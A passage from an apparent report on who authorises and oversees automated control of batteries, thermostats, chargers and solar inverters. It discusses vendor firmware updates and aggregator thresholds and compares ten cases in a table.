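The faults covered in earlier sections give some support to this description. Suppliers' updates led to the wrong settings at Hornsdale and the zero forecasts for 34 Australian power plants. One manufacturer's protection setting disconnected many of its home batteries in South Australia in November 2022.

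These cases show that vendors were able to change how equipment behaved, but not that they had permission to do so. Neither Hornsdale's owner nor AEMO agreed to a weaker response. The faults are a biased sample, because nobody publishes a count of the updates that went well. Owners can keep some control by testing each update, as Hornsdale's owner now does. The Australian Energy Regulator expects owners of bidding software to monitor their suppliers.

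Size thresholds for aggregators would do little about this problem. Suppose one manufacturer has 20,000 batteries of 5 kW each, divided equally among five aggregators. Each aggregator controls 20 MW and stays below the proposed 30 MW threshold. But one bad update from the manufacturer could affect all 100 MW.

The same gap exists for large batteries. Each owner deliberately chose a supplier of bidding software, but nobody decided that two products should run two-thirds of the battery capacity for which Eschenbaum could identify the supplier. Authority can therefore build up with a vendor by aggregation, even when every customer is a well-advised company.

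Technical standards could reach vendors more directly, because they apply to every device of a given type, whoever operates it. Australia's energy ministers have endorsed a national framework for 2026 to 2029 that covers solar inverters, home batteries and electric vehicles, according to pv magazine's *Australia to introduce technical code for consumer energy resources* (2026). Hannam (2026) reported in *Expert committee to assist federal oversight of consumer energy resources* that the federal government plans to set and enforce the standards with help from an expert committee, and that the minister will have the final say. To prevent faults like Hornsdale's, the standards would need to cover updates after installation as well as the device as sold.

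### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to each case. With the solar backstop, staff give the order and software carries it out.

| Case | Who granted the authority | What the software may change | Limits outside the software | Who can see and override it | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Google, for its own buildings | Cooling setpoints | Separate checks in the local control system | Google's operators | Wasted energy or hot servers, at Google's expense |
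| Hornsdale's frequency response | The owner, with AEMO's registration | Charging and discharging power | Rated power; the agreed droop was only a firmware setting | The owner, though AEMO found the fault | Less protection for the grid; a penalty and repayment for the owner |
| Large-battery bids in the NEM | Each battery's owner | Quantities in each price band | Price cap, and band prices fixed the day before | The owner; the regulator sees bids but not the settings behind them | Lost revenue for the owner, or higher prices for customers |
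| Large-battery offers in Texas | Each battery's owner | Prices and quantities | Price cap, and ERCOT's check on stored energy | The owner; ERCOT sees output and charge | Lost revenue, or unnecessary power stations started |
| Thermostats | Customers, often by ticking a box | Temperature or running time | Few beyond the programme's terms | Usually the customer, but not in a lockout | Uncomfortable homes |
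| South Australia's home batteries | Households; AEMO for frequency services | Charging and discharging | Export limits and voltage protection | The aggregator; AEMO closed its live data feeds in 2021 | Missing frequency response, shared by all grid users |
| California's home batteries | Households, through aggregators | Discharging during events | Battery size | The aggregator; the grid operator sees total demand | Less evening supply than expected |
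| Texas's home-battery pilot | Households, network companies and ERCOT | Charging, discharging and offers | ERCOT's caps on the total | The aggregator; ERCOT sees each fleet's total output | Missing reserves, or a worse overload on a line |
| British car charging | Drivers, through an app | Charging times | Charger size and a random delay | The driver and the supplier | A car that isn't ready, or a sudden jump in demand |
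| Australia's solar backstop | State rules | Solar output and exports | A fallback limit stored in newer inverters | The network company, which could not see every house in 2022 | Lost income for households, or an unstable grid |

In every row, someone gave permission for the individual device or plant, so the software has some authority to act. Often, though, nobody who has to keep the grid stable has approved the total. Large batteries largely avoid this problem because each one registers with the operator at its full size. Among the home fleets, only those in the Texas pilot have a ceiling that the grid operator chose. The aggregation argument is therefore strongest for home batteries and car chargers outside dispatch, where a fleet can reach the size of a power station before anyone has decided its obligations to the grid.
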